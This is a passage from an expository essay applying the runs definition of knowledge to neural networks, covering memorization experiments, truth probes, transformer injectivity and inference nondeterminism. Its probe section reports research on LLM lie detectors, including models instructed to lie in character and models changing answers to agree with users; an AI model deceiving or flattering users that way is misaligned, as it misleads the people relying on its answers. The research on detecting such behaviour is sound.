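Finally, the runs can begin before training and differ in the training text. These are the runs that matter for facts stored in the weights. An initial state can also combine these options by specifying a training text, a seed and a prompt.

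### Adding runs to the two-bit network

Suppose topic and sender always agree, so that only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) can occur. The output is 1 only on (1,1), so if the local state is the output, the network knows the sender, which it did not know when all four runs were possible. Its weights, computation and local state have not changed.

| Inputs that can occur | What the network knows when the output is 0 | What it knows when the output is 1 |
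|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1) | topic 0, sender 0 | topic 1, sender 1 |
| (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) | topic 0, sender 0 | topic 1 |
| all four | topic 0 | topic 1 |

Halpern has a similar example with three processes in a row, each of which starts with a binary value. If all eight combinations can occur, the third process does not initially know the first one's value. If only the four combinations in which the first and third processes have the same value can occur, the third knows the first one's value before any message has arrived.

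In the table, adding runs never gives the network knowledge of a topic or a sender. The same is true of ground facts in general. Let R′ be a larger run space that contains every run of R, and suppose that, relative to R′, the agent knows the ground fact P at a point x of R. Then P holds at every point of R′ where the agent has the same local state as at x. These points include all such points of R, so the agent also knows P at x relative to R.

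The proof assumes that whether P is true at a point does not depend on which other runs are possible. This assumption fails for facts about what the network does not know. If only (0,0) and (1,1) are possible, the network knows the sender, so it cannot know that it doesn't. If all four runs are possible, the network does not know the sender at any point after the computation, so it knows that it doesn't. Adding runs has therefore given the network knowledge it did not have before.

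Someone who claims that a network knows a ground fact should therefore test the claim in the largest run space that anyone might reasonably propose, because a claim that holds there also holds in all the smaller ones. The smallest run space is the right test for a claim that the network does not know the fact, because a counterexample found there remains a counterexample when runs are added.

The proof also requires the larger run space to contain all the runs of the smaller one. This can fail when agents act on tests for knowledge, as in the muddy children puzzle. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know they are muddy. Both first answer no. Each then reasons that if she were clean, the other would have answered yes, so both answer yes to the second question.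 Suppose the father says instead that the first child is muddy, which leaves fewer initial states. The first child now answers yes at once, whether or not the second child is muddy, so the second child learns nothing from the answer and never finds out whether she is muddy. As Halpern explains, the extra information has removed the informative "no". Because the children's answers have changed, the new runs are not a subset of the old ones.

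A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input and seed, no matter which runs an observer counts as possible, so restricting the initial states leaves a subset of the original runs.

### Facts in the weights

Suppose that Paris is the capital of France throughout every run. Then any agent knows this, even a rock or a network with random weights, because an agent whose local state never changes still knows whatever is always true in every run. So if all runs start after training and the facts about the world are the same in each, "the model knows that Paris is the capital" is true but gives no information about the model.

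The claim that a model knows a fact is informative about the model only if the fact is false in some of the possible runs. The weights must also differ between those runs and the runs in which the fact is true. The runs must therefore begin before training, and the training text must vary with the fact.

Suppose messages with sender bit 1 come from either Alice or Bob, and training sets the sender bit's coefficient to 0.01 if the training text names Alice and to 0.02 if it names Bob. At first, the run space contains only runs A and B below, in which the training text is true.

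| Run | Person behind sender bit 1 | Person named in the training text | Coefficient after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alice | Alice | 0.01 |
| B | Bob | Bob | 0.02 |
| C | Bob | Alice | 0.01 |

If the local state includes the weights, the network knows who the sender is in both runs. If we add run C, in which the training text is false, the coefficient 0.01 occurs both when the sender is Alice and when it is Bob. The network then no longer knows in run A that the sender is Alice, even though its training text in run A was true and nothing that happens in that run has changed. It still knows in run A that its training text names Alice, and in run B that the sender is Bob.

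The network has the fact of who the sender is in its weights, but its activations carry it only when the message is relevant. Suppose the local state is h and the possible runs are A and B. If a message arrives with topic 1 and sender bit 1, h is 2.01 with one coefficient and 2.02 with the other, so h determines who the sender is. If the sender bit is 0, the coefficient has no effect and h is 2 in both runs, so h does not determine the sender.

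For a real model, run C corresponds to a world where the reference books and websites in the training text all give the wrong date for the founding of the World Health Organization. This is far-fetched, but the definition doesn't exclude a run for being far-fetched. If we include run C among the possible runs, the model knows only what its training text contained. If we exclude it, we can say that the model knows the date, but only by assuming that the text is reliable about it.

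Arithmetic facts are the same in every run, whichever training histories we include, so by this definition even a rock knows that 7 + 6 = 13. The definition leaves out what a model can compute, so we can't use it to determine whether training taught a model to add.

### Experiments that vary the training text

Researchers can produce some alternative training histories by training many models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines a document's counterfactual memorization as the average accuracy on that document of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction, given the preceding text, is correct.

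Training new models for each document would take too much compute, so the researchers used the same models for every document in a collection. They took about two million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. The models had about 112 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

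A news notice in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised the share of its tokens that models predicted correctly by 65 percentage points. Two articles about stock options, written from the same template and differing mainly in the company and the figures, scored about 0.036. The collection contained many similar articles, so models could predict these two well without training on them. The hardest texts also scored low, because even models trained on them could not predict them.

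A text can score low even when the weights carry a lot of information about it, because the runs differ in whether one document is present, and its near-duplicates can replace it. If the runs differed in whether the whole template was present, the same articles would presumably score much higher.

More recent methods need fewer models. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a set of records into random halves and train one model on each. They then compare the log-probabilities the two models give to the sensitive tokens in a record that only one of them was trained on. Patterns that both halves share raise both probabilities and largely cancel out, so the remaining difference comes from the particular record. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids retraining by comparing a model's loss on a string with its loss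 on equally frequent strings that it was not trained on.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also designed facts that a model could not have worked out. They attached an invented identifier to each medical case, trained models to give the diagnosis, and then asked for it from the identifier alone. In another experiment, each invented job applicant had a portal number that followed from details in the application by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers, provided training stopped when the loss on held-out data was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorised more of them. Across the experiments, memorisation kept growing after that stopping point, until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to get there.

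These experiments show that the weights depend on a record by varying whether it is in the training data, but they do not vary its contents. Testing whether the weights determine an applicant's number also requires runs where the same applicant has a different number, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of a removed fact. An invented number suits this test because we can change it without changing anything else in the world.

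### Probes that work on one dataset and fail on another

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, usually to detect a single property such as whether a statement is true. The test dataset acts as a small run space. A probe that detects truth perfectly on that dataset may be responding to something else that accompanies truth there, just as the small network's output reveals the sender when topic and sender always agree.

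*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every true answer came from the model as a helpful assistant and every false one from the model in character, so the instructions alone were enough to tell which answers were true. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the instructions for the character. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule. For example, the instructions asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the true answer was "(13)" while the false one was "[11]".

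The table gives results for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each number is the share of pairs that the probe ranked correctly, as in Gekhman and colleagues' study. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranked every pair incorrectly.

| Training data for the probe | Original instructions | Same instructions for both answers | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
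| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements, plus true answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows show probes from earlier work. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the formatting test, and the exception did badly elsewhere. Models learn during training both to be honest and to follow instructions, so truth and obedience usually go together. In the small network, a probe that responds to large values of h identifies the sender perfectly if only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. On (1,0) and (0,1) it is always wrong, because h is 2 when the sender is 0 and 0.01 when the sender is 1.

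The third row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. Though it is a linear classifier like the others, it succeeded on all the tests. The activations therefore carried the information all along, and the larger run space removed knowledge only from the earlier probes' scores. Similarly, the second decimal digit of h still determines the sender when all four inputs occur.

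That probe may well fail on another dataset. On a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and on two others that separated truth from likelihood and from a character's beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that some confusions probably remain undiscovered.

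Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same pattern with other kinds of text. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics also worked on one another's data. But they scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when it was instructed to speak as a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

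Ying and colleagues infer that a model may have a general representation of truth even if a probe fails on new data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) had attributed such failures to the low similarity between probes trained on different tasks. The joint probe supports Ying and colleagues' view. However, they also found that pushing the activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use the information that the joint probe finds.

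How much knowledge is lost when more runs count as possible depends on the variable and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but scored about 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers it worked on both. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements worked on negated ones for none of six topics in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, but for all six in the Llama 3.1 chat model with 70 billion.

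### Whether any run space is privileged

The definition does not say which runs to include, and the choice can change whether a network counts as knowing something. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable kind of process produced it, has a similar problem. The process behind any belief belongs to many kinds. Someone who believes a headline in a satirical newspaper formed the belief by reading, by reading a newspaper and by reading satire, and these differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman pressed this objection, called the generality problem, in 1998. They require a principled solution, so reliabilists may not choose the kind of process case by case to match their intuitions.

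Choosing which runs are possible raises the same problem. An agent knows almost every lasting fact about its surroundings if only the actual run counts, and almost none if every run does. Between these extremes, someone who already believes that a model knows a fact can leave out the runs that would refute this. Conee and Feldman discuss the suggestion that a process is reliable if it usually yields truths across "situations of the sort we typically encounter". For a language model, this suggestion would favour runs from deployment traffic, but someone would still have to decide which requests are typical.

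Specifying a setting partly meets the demand for a principle. Researchers can fix the initial states and the environment's behaviour before they look at any verdict about what the network knows, and the runs then follow without further choices. But other settings may be equally principled. According to the overview at PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, philosophers have not settled whether any proposed solution is satisfactory.

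One reply is that knowledge requires an agent to rule out only the relevant alternatives. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra. She has not checked whether it is a mule painted with stripes, but ordinarily we would say she knows it is a zebra. Dretske concluded that she can know this without knowing that the animal is not a painted mule.

That conclusion is inconsistent with the runs account, in which an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the run space contains no painted mules, the visitor trivially knows that the animal is not one. If it contains a run where a painted mule looks the same to her as a zebra, she does not know that the animal is a zebra.

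David Lewis's version fits the runs account better. For Lewis, someone knows a fact if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we properly ignore. The run space would then consist of the possibilities that we may not ignore. Under one of Lewis's rules, we may never ignore what is actually the case, so the run space must contain the actual run. People break this rule if they test a probe only on simple statements and then use it on a model that is playing a character, because the run space they tested leaves out the actual run. Under another rule, we are not ignoring a possibility if we are paying attention to it. So if an engineer raises the possibility that an impostor sent the message, the model may no longer count as knowing that it came from Alice, even though the model hasn't changed.

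Under Lewis's rule of resemblance, a possibility counts if it is saliently similar to one we may not ignore. Any run that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one resembles it in the agent's local state. If that similarity were enough, every indistinguishable run would count, and the agent would know almost nothing about the world. Lewis therefore excluded similarity in the agent's evidence from the rule. He admitted that this exception looked ad hoc, though he thought it made sense given what we use claims about knowledge for.

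## What happens when states must match exactly

So far, two local states have counted as the same only if they match exactly. A language model's state consists of thousands of numbers, and it is not obvious whether two different prompts ever produce exactly the same state. Several of a transformer's operations, on their own, map different inputs to the same output, so people have often assumed that the model as a whole loses part of its input.

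A function is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs, so that one could in principle recover the input from the output. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this is almost surely true of the function from a prompt to a transformer language model's activations at the last token after the final layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this vector of activations. If developers draw the initial weights at random and train the model for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, no two prompts within the context limit have the same last-token vector.

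### How the proof works

With unknown weights a and b in place of the coefficients 2 and 0.01, the small network computes h = at + bs. The inputs (0,0) and (0,1) give the same h only if b = 0, and the other pairs of inputs add the conditions a = 0, a = b and a = −b. Each condition is a line in the plane of possible weights. A line has no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall on one of these four lines with probability zero.

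The conditions for a collision in a transformer are far too complicated to write down, but the proof only needs the last-token vector to be a real-analytic function of the weights. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions. A transformer consists of such operations, so its last-token vector is real-analytic too.

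Given two different prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the weights are θ. D is also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume, like a line in a plane). So if D(θ) > 0 for even one choice of weights, the two prompts have different last-token vectors for almost all weights.

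Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they set all the layers' weights to zero. The last-token vector is then the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, and they choose these so that the sums differ between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only before the last token, they set one part of the attention mechanism so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copies information from it. There are finitely many pairs of prompts within the context limit, so their collision sets together still have measure zero.

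This covers networks with random weights, but training might move the weights into the collision set. Suppose we train the small network to ignore the sender, with the loss b²/2. The gradient is b, so a step of size η replaces b with (1 − η)b. A step of size 1 sets every b to 0, which maps the whole plane of weights onto a collision line. A smaller step shrinks b but never makes it 0.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a gradient step on a transformer, with step size η between 0 and 1, never maps a set of weights with positive volume to a set with zero volume. The factor by which a step scales small volumes is a real-analytic function of the weights, so if it is nonzero at one point, it is nonzero almost everywhere. When all the weights are zero, the factor is (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the length of the model's vectors and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens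 and the training target. This is positive because η and ‖w‖ are both below 1. The step is locally reversible wherever the factor is nonzero, so only a set of weights with measure zero can land in the collision set. The same holds for every further step.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

The proof needs smooth operations, and the small network's threshold is not smooth. The threshold also sends four inputs to two outputs, so some inputs must collide whatever the weights are. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all were real-analytic. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, on single examples or batches, but developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods such as Adam. It also does not rule out deliberate collisions, such as those made by giving two tokens identical vectors.

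The most important assumption is that the weights and activations are real numbers with infinitely many digits. The same proof works for a single coordinate of the last-token vector, because we can choose the hand-made weights so that the prompts differ in that coordinate. So in exact arithmetic, one number inside the network identifies a prompt of any length, much as h identifies both bits. But a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so it can't distinguish more prompts than that.

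The whole vector can also distinguish only a limited number of inputs. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the last-token vector has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 2^67,000 strings of 4,000 tokens, a length well within what the model accepts. Some of these strings must therefore have the same last-token vector. The cache avoids this limit because it grows with every token.

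The theorem does not strictly apply to a model on a computer. A computer can store only a finite set of possible weights, and a finite set has measure zero, so the exceptional set could in principle contain all of them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether collisions occur in practice.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion in all, in models such as GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They counted two vectors as colliding if the distance between them was less than 0.000001, and found no collisions in any layer. The closest vectors in the first layer of the Llama model were 0.001 apart, and distances generally grew in later layers.

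The researchers also made a harder test from the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together. They appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt and compared the results, which they put at more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. They also found none in three models quantized to 4 and 8 bits, although storing weights with fewer bits might be expected to cause some. In these quantized models, the smallest distances in the final layer were larger than at full precision.

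The texts with the closest vectors were usually almost identical, such as two copies of a Python file, one of which ended in an extra blank line. In another test, 10,000 different passages all ended with the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model predicts "dog" every time, but the last-token vectors were still well apart. The vector therefore still identifies the earlier passage, even though the token sampled from it gives no information about that passage.

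These searches cover a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the counting argument guarantees that 16-bit collisions exist. But a search of random pairs or ordinary use of the model would almost certainly never reveal one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, uses the vectors at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later token. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every token from 4-bit versions of two larger models while trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary at each step. So anyone who stores a user's activations, or a cache that gives access to them, has in effect stored the text.

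### What the network then knows

Suppose the local state is the last-token vector, the weights are the same in every run, the computation is deterministic, and different contexts give different last-token vectors. Then two points are indistinguishable exactly when the model has the same context at both. So the model knows a fact at a point if and only if the fact holds at every point in the run space where the model has the same context.

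When states must match exactly, it makes no difference whether the local state is the context, the cache or the activations, except in systems whose caches keep traces of text that has left the context. The context determines the cache and the newest token, these determine the last-token vector, and by injectivity that vector determines the context, so all three distinguish the same points. A single vector from a middle layer also gives the same results, because the hand-made weights in the proof need only the first layer. The choice of local state therefore matters much less, although using the sampled token still gives less knowledge, and including memory files or a complete history may give more.

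The model knows everything about its own text, including how often the letter e occurs in it and whether a 50-digit number in it is prime. If the context contains a computer program, the model knows whether that program would ever stop, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. The model counts as knowing these facts because the context settles them, which is all the definition requires.

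The model knows much less about the world. If an impostor could have written "This message is from Alice", injectivity doesn't help the model know who sent the message, because runs with the same text produce the same activations. With exact matching, whether the model knows a given fact about the world depends almost entirely on the choice of possible runs.

### Untrained networks

The theorem holds for random weights, before any training. An untrained transformer therefore knows the same facts about its context as a trained one with the same architecture, including whether the text is a threat, a poem or a proof with a mistake in it. The small network with random coefficients likewise knows both the topic and the sender.

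If "the model knows that this message is a threat" means only that the model's activations determine that it is one, the claim is also true of an untrained network, so it can't describe what training achieved. Training does affect what information the weights carry about the world, if the weights are part of the local state and the possible runs begin before training. It also affects which facts about the text a simple probe can read from the activations and which facts influence the answer, but requiring states to match exactly leaves out both of these effects.

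Training normally can't remove this knowledge either. When we trained the small network to ignore the sender, b fell from 0.01 to 0.005 and on towards zero. At b = 0.000001 the sender has practically no effect, but the network still knows who sent the message.

### Exact output probabilities

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from the last-token vector to the next-token probabilities. The map from vector to probabilities is also real-analytic, so the proof needs only one choice of weights that gives two given prompts different probabilities. It takes the earlier construction and sets the final weights so that the two prompts favour different tokens. The rest of the proof carries over, as do its assumptions, including exact arithmetic. A model's exact output probabilities therefore distinguish as many contexts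 as its activations do.

The example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, in which the probabilities depend on the activation a and not on b, only seems to conflict with this. Two prompts would need exactly the same a for the probabilities not to distinguish them, and in a trained model this almost surely never happens. Prompts with different values of b will also have different values of a, though perhaps only in the tenth decimal place. With exact matching, both views give the same knowledge, so the advantage that Gekhman and colleagues found for a classifier on activations must lie in how easily it can extract the information.

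A model gives every token some probability, so if the software samples from the full distribution, any prompt could have produced any text. By the definition, a reader who sees only the text, and not the probabilities, therefore never knows the prompt, however much text there is. The text can still be excellent evidence of what the prompt said. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it write 10,000 number sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompts they reconstructed from these sequences named the animal. Their software dropped the least likely tokens, though, so it did not sample from quite the full distribution.

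### Adding noise to the small network

The same thing happens inside a network with noisy activations. Suppose the small network's local state is h plus a random error, and the run space includes every possible error.

If the error is Gaussian, it can take any value, though large values are very unlikely. Any reading can then occur with any of the four inputs, so the network never knows the topic or the sender. The size of the noise makes no difference. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a reading of 2 is 1,990 standard deviations from the nearest noise-free value with topic 0. A run with topic 0 could still produce that reading, and the definition counts every possible run, however unlikely.

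If the error has a maximum, the result depends on how the maximum compares with the distances between the values of h.

| Error in the reading | Does the network know the topic? | Does it know the sender? |
|---|---|---|
| None | always | always |
| At most 0.004 | always | always |
| At most 0.02 | always | at some readings |
| Gaussian, of any size | never | never |

With an error of at most 0.004, topic 0 gives readings from −0.004 to 0.004 for sender 0 and from 0.006 to 0.014 for sender 1. The two senders' ranges don't overlap for either topic, so every reading determines the input. With an error of at most 0.02, the ranges for topic 0 are −0.02 to 0.02 for sender 0 and −0.01 to 0.03 for sender 1. A reading of 0.025 can then come only from sender 1, but a reading of 0.01 can come from either. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, the network knows the sender a quarter of the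 time, and whether it does depends on the error as well as the input.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for prompt recovery. SipIt still recovers the whole prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors for different next tokens. In the small network, the smallest distance is 0.01, so the maximum error of 0.004 meets this condition.

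Exact matching therefore gives odd comparisons. Gaussian noise of one billionth removes all of the network's knowledge of its input, but noise of up to 0.9 leaves its knowledge of the topic intact. Definitions that use probability or a tolerance avoid this problem, but they require further choices.

### How noisy language models are

Because exact matching is so sensitive to the kind of noise, it matters what the noise in real models is like. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The temperature was 0, meaning the model always takes the most probable token, so chance should have played no part. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman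 was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 from left to right, but 0.1 if the computer does the subtraction first. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines fixed the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

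*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the processors can also change the answers, and that in reasoning models small early differences grow into different chains of thought. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 returned fluctuating probabilities when sent the single letter "x" over two weeks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such fluctuations are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

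Reusing a cache can have the same effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks with one request at a time, so batch size could not vary. When the software recomputed everything from the context, repeated runs agreed on every token and every reported probability. When it reused stored results for the start of the context, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. Both methods would give identical numbers in exact arithmetic. On a real server, the same context can lead to two different sets of activations, so what the network counts as knowing can depend slightly on whether its local state is the context or the activations.

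Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much the gap between a model's two highest scores changes when the model processes a text in a batch instead of alone. Running the text alone twice gave identical results. At 16-bit precision, about half of the changes were exactly zero, and the statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64 were exactly the same. Texts of 512 tokens showed no changes at any batch size they tested. This pattern does not resemble Gaussian noise, and they conclude that the changes come from a small number of fixed ways of doing the arithmetic.

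If the run space contains only runs in which each context has a limited set of possible activations, the model still knows the context as long as the sets for different contexts do not overlap. Gaussian noise destroys this knowledge because it allows any activations to occur with any context. Such runs are physically possible, since a memory fault could change one vector into another. If the run space includes every conceivable memory fault, the model knows nothing about its input.

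### Whether activations carry facts about the server

Rounding can also give a model knowledge that no one intended it to have. Suppose the small network runs on a server that adds 0.003 to h when the server is busy. Now h has eight distinct possible values, so the network knows the topic, the sender and whether the server is busy. If the server adds 0.01 instead, h = 0.01 can mean sender 1 on a quiet server or sender 0 on a busy one, so at that value the network knows neither the sender nor whether the server is busy.

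Similarly, if a context produces certain activations only in large batches, and no other context ever produces them, then a language model with those activations knows that it is sharing the server with other requests. Thinking Machines attribute the effect to batch size and rule out a leak of information between requests, so the activations don't reveal what the other users wrote. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that a model could not tell these sizes apart, although the statistics describe only the scores and not all the activations. A reused cache may reveal something about earlier traffic. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that repeated runs differed mainly because the server had kept stored conversations, and that they agreed exactly once the researchers restored the server's earlier state.

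The rule of thumb does not exclude these rounding differences from the local state, because they sometimes change what the model writes. Suppose the model answers the question about Feynman with "New York City" only when the batch has a certain size. At temperature 0 the activations determine the token, so giving this answer is a conscious action in Moses's sense, and that batch size is a necessary condition for it. His theorem then implies that the model knows the size of the batch whenever it answers "New York City".

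## Grouping activations into cells

With exact matching, two states count as different whether they differ by 100 or only in the tenth decimal place. One way to ignore small differences is to divide all possible states into groups, called cells, and count two states as the same if they belong to the same cell. This division is called a coarse-graining. The cells must form a partition, which means that every possible state belongs to exactly one cell.

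The S5 laws also hold for knowledge over cells. Let v be the view, and let c be the function that maps each state to its cell. Then c(v(r, m)) is also a view, which returns a cell instead of the exact state, and the S5 laws hold for every view. They could fail if cells overlapped, because a state y could share one cell with x and another with z, although x and z share none. An agent could then know a fact without knowing that it knows it.

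A view that returns cells is coarser than one that returns exact states. By the earlier proof about finer views, grouping can therefore remove a network's knowledge of a ground fact but never add it. For example, a network whose activations carry Gaussian noise knows neither of its input bits under exact matching, so it still knows neither after grouping. Removing knowledge is useful because exact matching ascribes so much of it, even to untrained networks.

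### Fixed bins

The simplest cells are intervals of equal width, called bins. In the small network, h takes the values 0, 0.01, 2 and 2.01, and what the network counts as knowing depends on where the bin boundaries fall among these values.

| Cells for h | Values that share a cell | What the network knows |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1, with a boundary at 0 | 0 with 0.01, and 2 with 2.01 | the topic |
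| Width 0.005, with a boundary at 0 | none | both bits |
| One cut at 2.005 | 0, 0.01 and 2 | both bits on (1,1), neither bit on the other inputs |
| Width 1, with a boundary at 0.005 | none | both bits |

With the single cut, the upper cell contains only the value 2.01, so on the input (1,1) the network knows both bits. The other three inputs fall in the lower cell. The topic is 0 on two of them and 1 on the third, and the sender also varies, so there the network knows only that the two bits are not both 1.

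Bins can remove the accidental knowledge that exact matching produces. When a busy server adds 0.003 to h, the network knows under exact matching whether the server is busy. With bins of width 0.005, the values 0 and 0.003 share a cell, as do 0.01 and 0.013, 2 and 2.003, and 2.01 and 2.013. The network then still knows both bits but no longer knows whether the server is busy.

Bins also make what the network knows depend on training again. When training shrinks the sender's coefficient from 0.01 towards zero, the network stops knowing the sender once the coefficient falls below 0.005, whereas under exact matching it never stopped. An untrained network with the random coefficients 0.3 and 0.4 has the values 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Bins of width 1 put all four values in the same cell, so this network knows neither bit, while the trained one knows the topic.

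The last row of the table shows the main weakness, which is that nothing about the network determines where the bins should start. The bins in that row are as wide as those in the first row but start 0.005 further along, so boundaries fall between 0 and 0.01 and between 2 and 2.01.

Narrower bins do not always give a finer partition, either. Bins of width 2.005 with a boundary at 0 put 2.01 in a cell of its own, so the network knows the sender on (1,1). Narrowing the bins to width 1 puts 2 and 2.01 in the same cell, so the network no longer knows the sender there. Narrowing is guaranteed to preserve knowledge only if each old bin is a union of new ones, as when we cut every bin in half.

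Whether the network counts as knowing a bit also depends on the scale of h. Suppose we multiply both coefficients by 100 and raise the threshold from 1 to 100. The output is the same for every input, but h now takes the values 0, 1, 200 and 201, so with bins of width 1 the network knows both bits. We could avoid this by measuring the width in standard deviations of h, but the standard deviation depends on which inputs we use to compute it.

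Activations with many coordinates raise a different problem. The last-token vector of the Llama model with 8 billion weights has 4,096 coordinates. Even cutting each coordinate just once produces 2^4,096 cells, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Unless the coordinates are strongly related, two different prompts will almost never share a cell, so the verdicts are the same as with exact matching.

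### Clusters and probes

Clustering puts the boundaries where the activations leave gaps. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its states and use an algorithm to group those that lie close together. K-means, for instance, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each state to its nearest centre. In the small network, two clusters give {0, 0.01} and {2, 2.01}, so the network knows the topic. Shifting or rescaling h does not change this result.

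With three clusters, one of the two pairs has to split, and either split gives the same total distance. If the first pair splits, the network knows the sender when the topic is 0, and if the second splits, it knows the sender when the topic is 1. A sample with more messages on topic 1 would favour splitting the second pair. So the number of clusters is another choice, and the sample of inputs affects the cells as well as the run space.

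A linear probe divides activation space into two cells with a flat cut. No single cut on h can identify the sender on every input, because the sender alternates between 0 and 1 as h increases. A cut at 1 gives the topic, and the network uses this same cut to compute its output.

Probes are seldom perfect, and under the runs definition a single exception rules out knowledge. If the local state is the side of a truth probe on which an activation falls, and the probe puts one false statement on its "true" side in any possible run, then the network does not know at any point on that side that the current statement is true. Probes that are nearly perfect on one dataset often fail on another, so the cells they define tend to give knowledge only when the set of possible runs is narrow.

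A perfect probe proves very little, however, if the run space is small enough. In a space with d coordinates, a flat cut can separate d + 1 points in every possible way, unless they lie in a special arrangement, such as three points on a line. A researcher with 4,096 coordinates and at most 4,097 statements can therefore expect to find a perfect probe for any labelling of the statements, even one made by tossing coins. This holds for untrained networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes and several other methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every such finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis about what the network computes.

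### Whether a cell and an input determine the next cell

A network that reads a sequence moves from cell to cell as it reads. A good grouping might be one in which the current cell and the next input always determine the next cell.

Suppose a network reads a series of messages, each with topic 0 or 1, and keeps a running number x that starts at 0. At each message it halves x and adds the new topic, so the topics 1, 0, 1 give x the values 1, 0.5 and 1.25. The exact value of x determines where every 1 occurred.

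We can divide the states into two cells, x < 1 and x ≥ 1. Whatever x was before, it is at least 1 after a topic of 1 and below 1 after a topic of 0. The next cell therefore depends only on the input, so the cells work as the states of a two-state machine. With this grouping, the network knows the latest topic and nothing about earlier ones.

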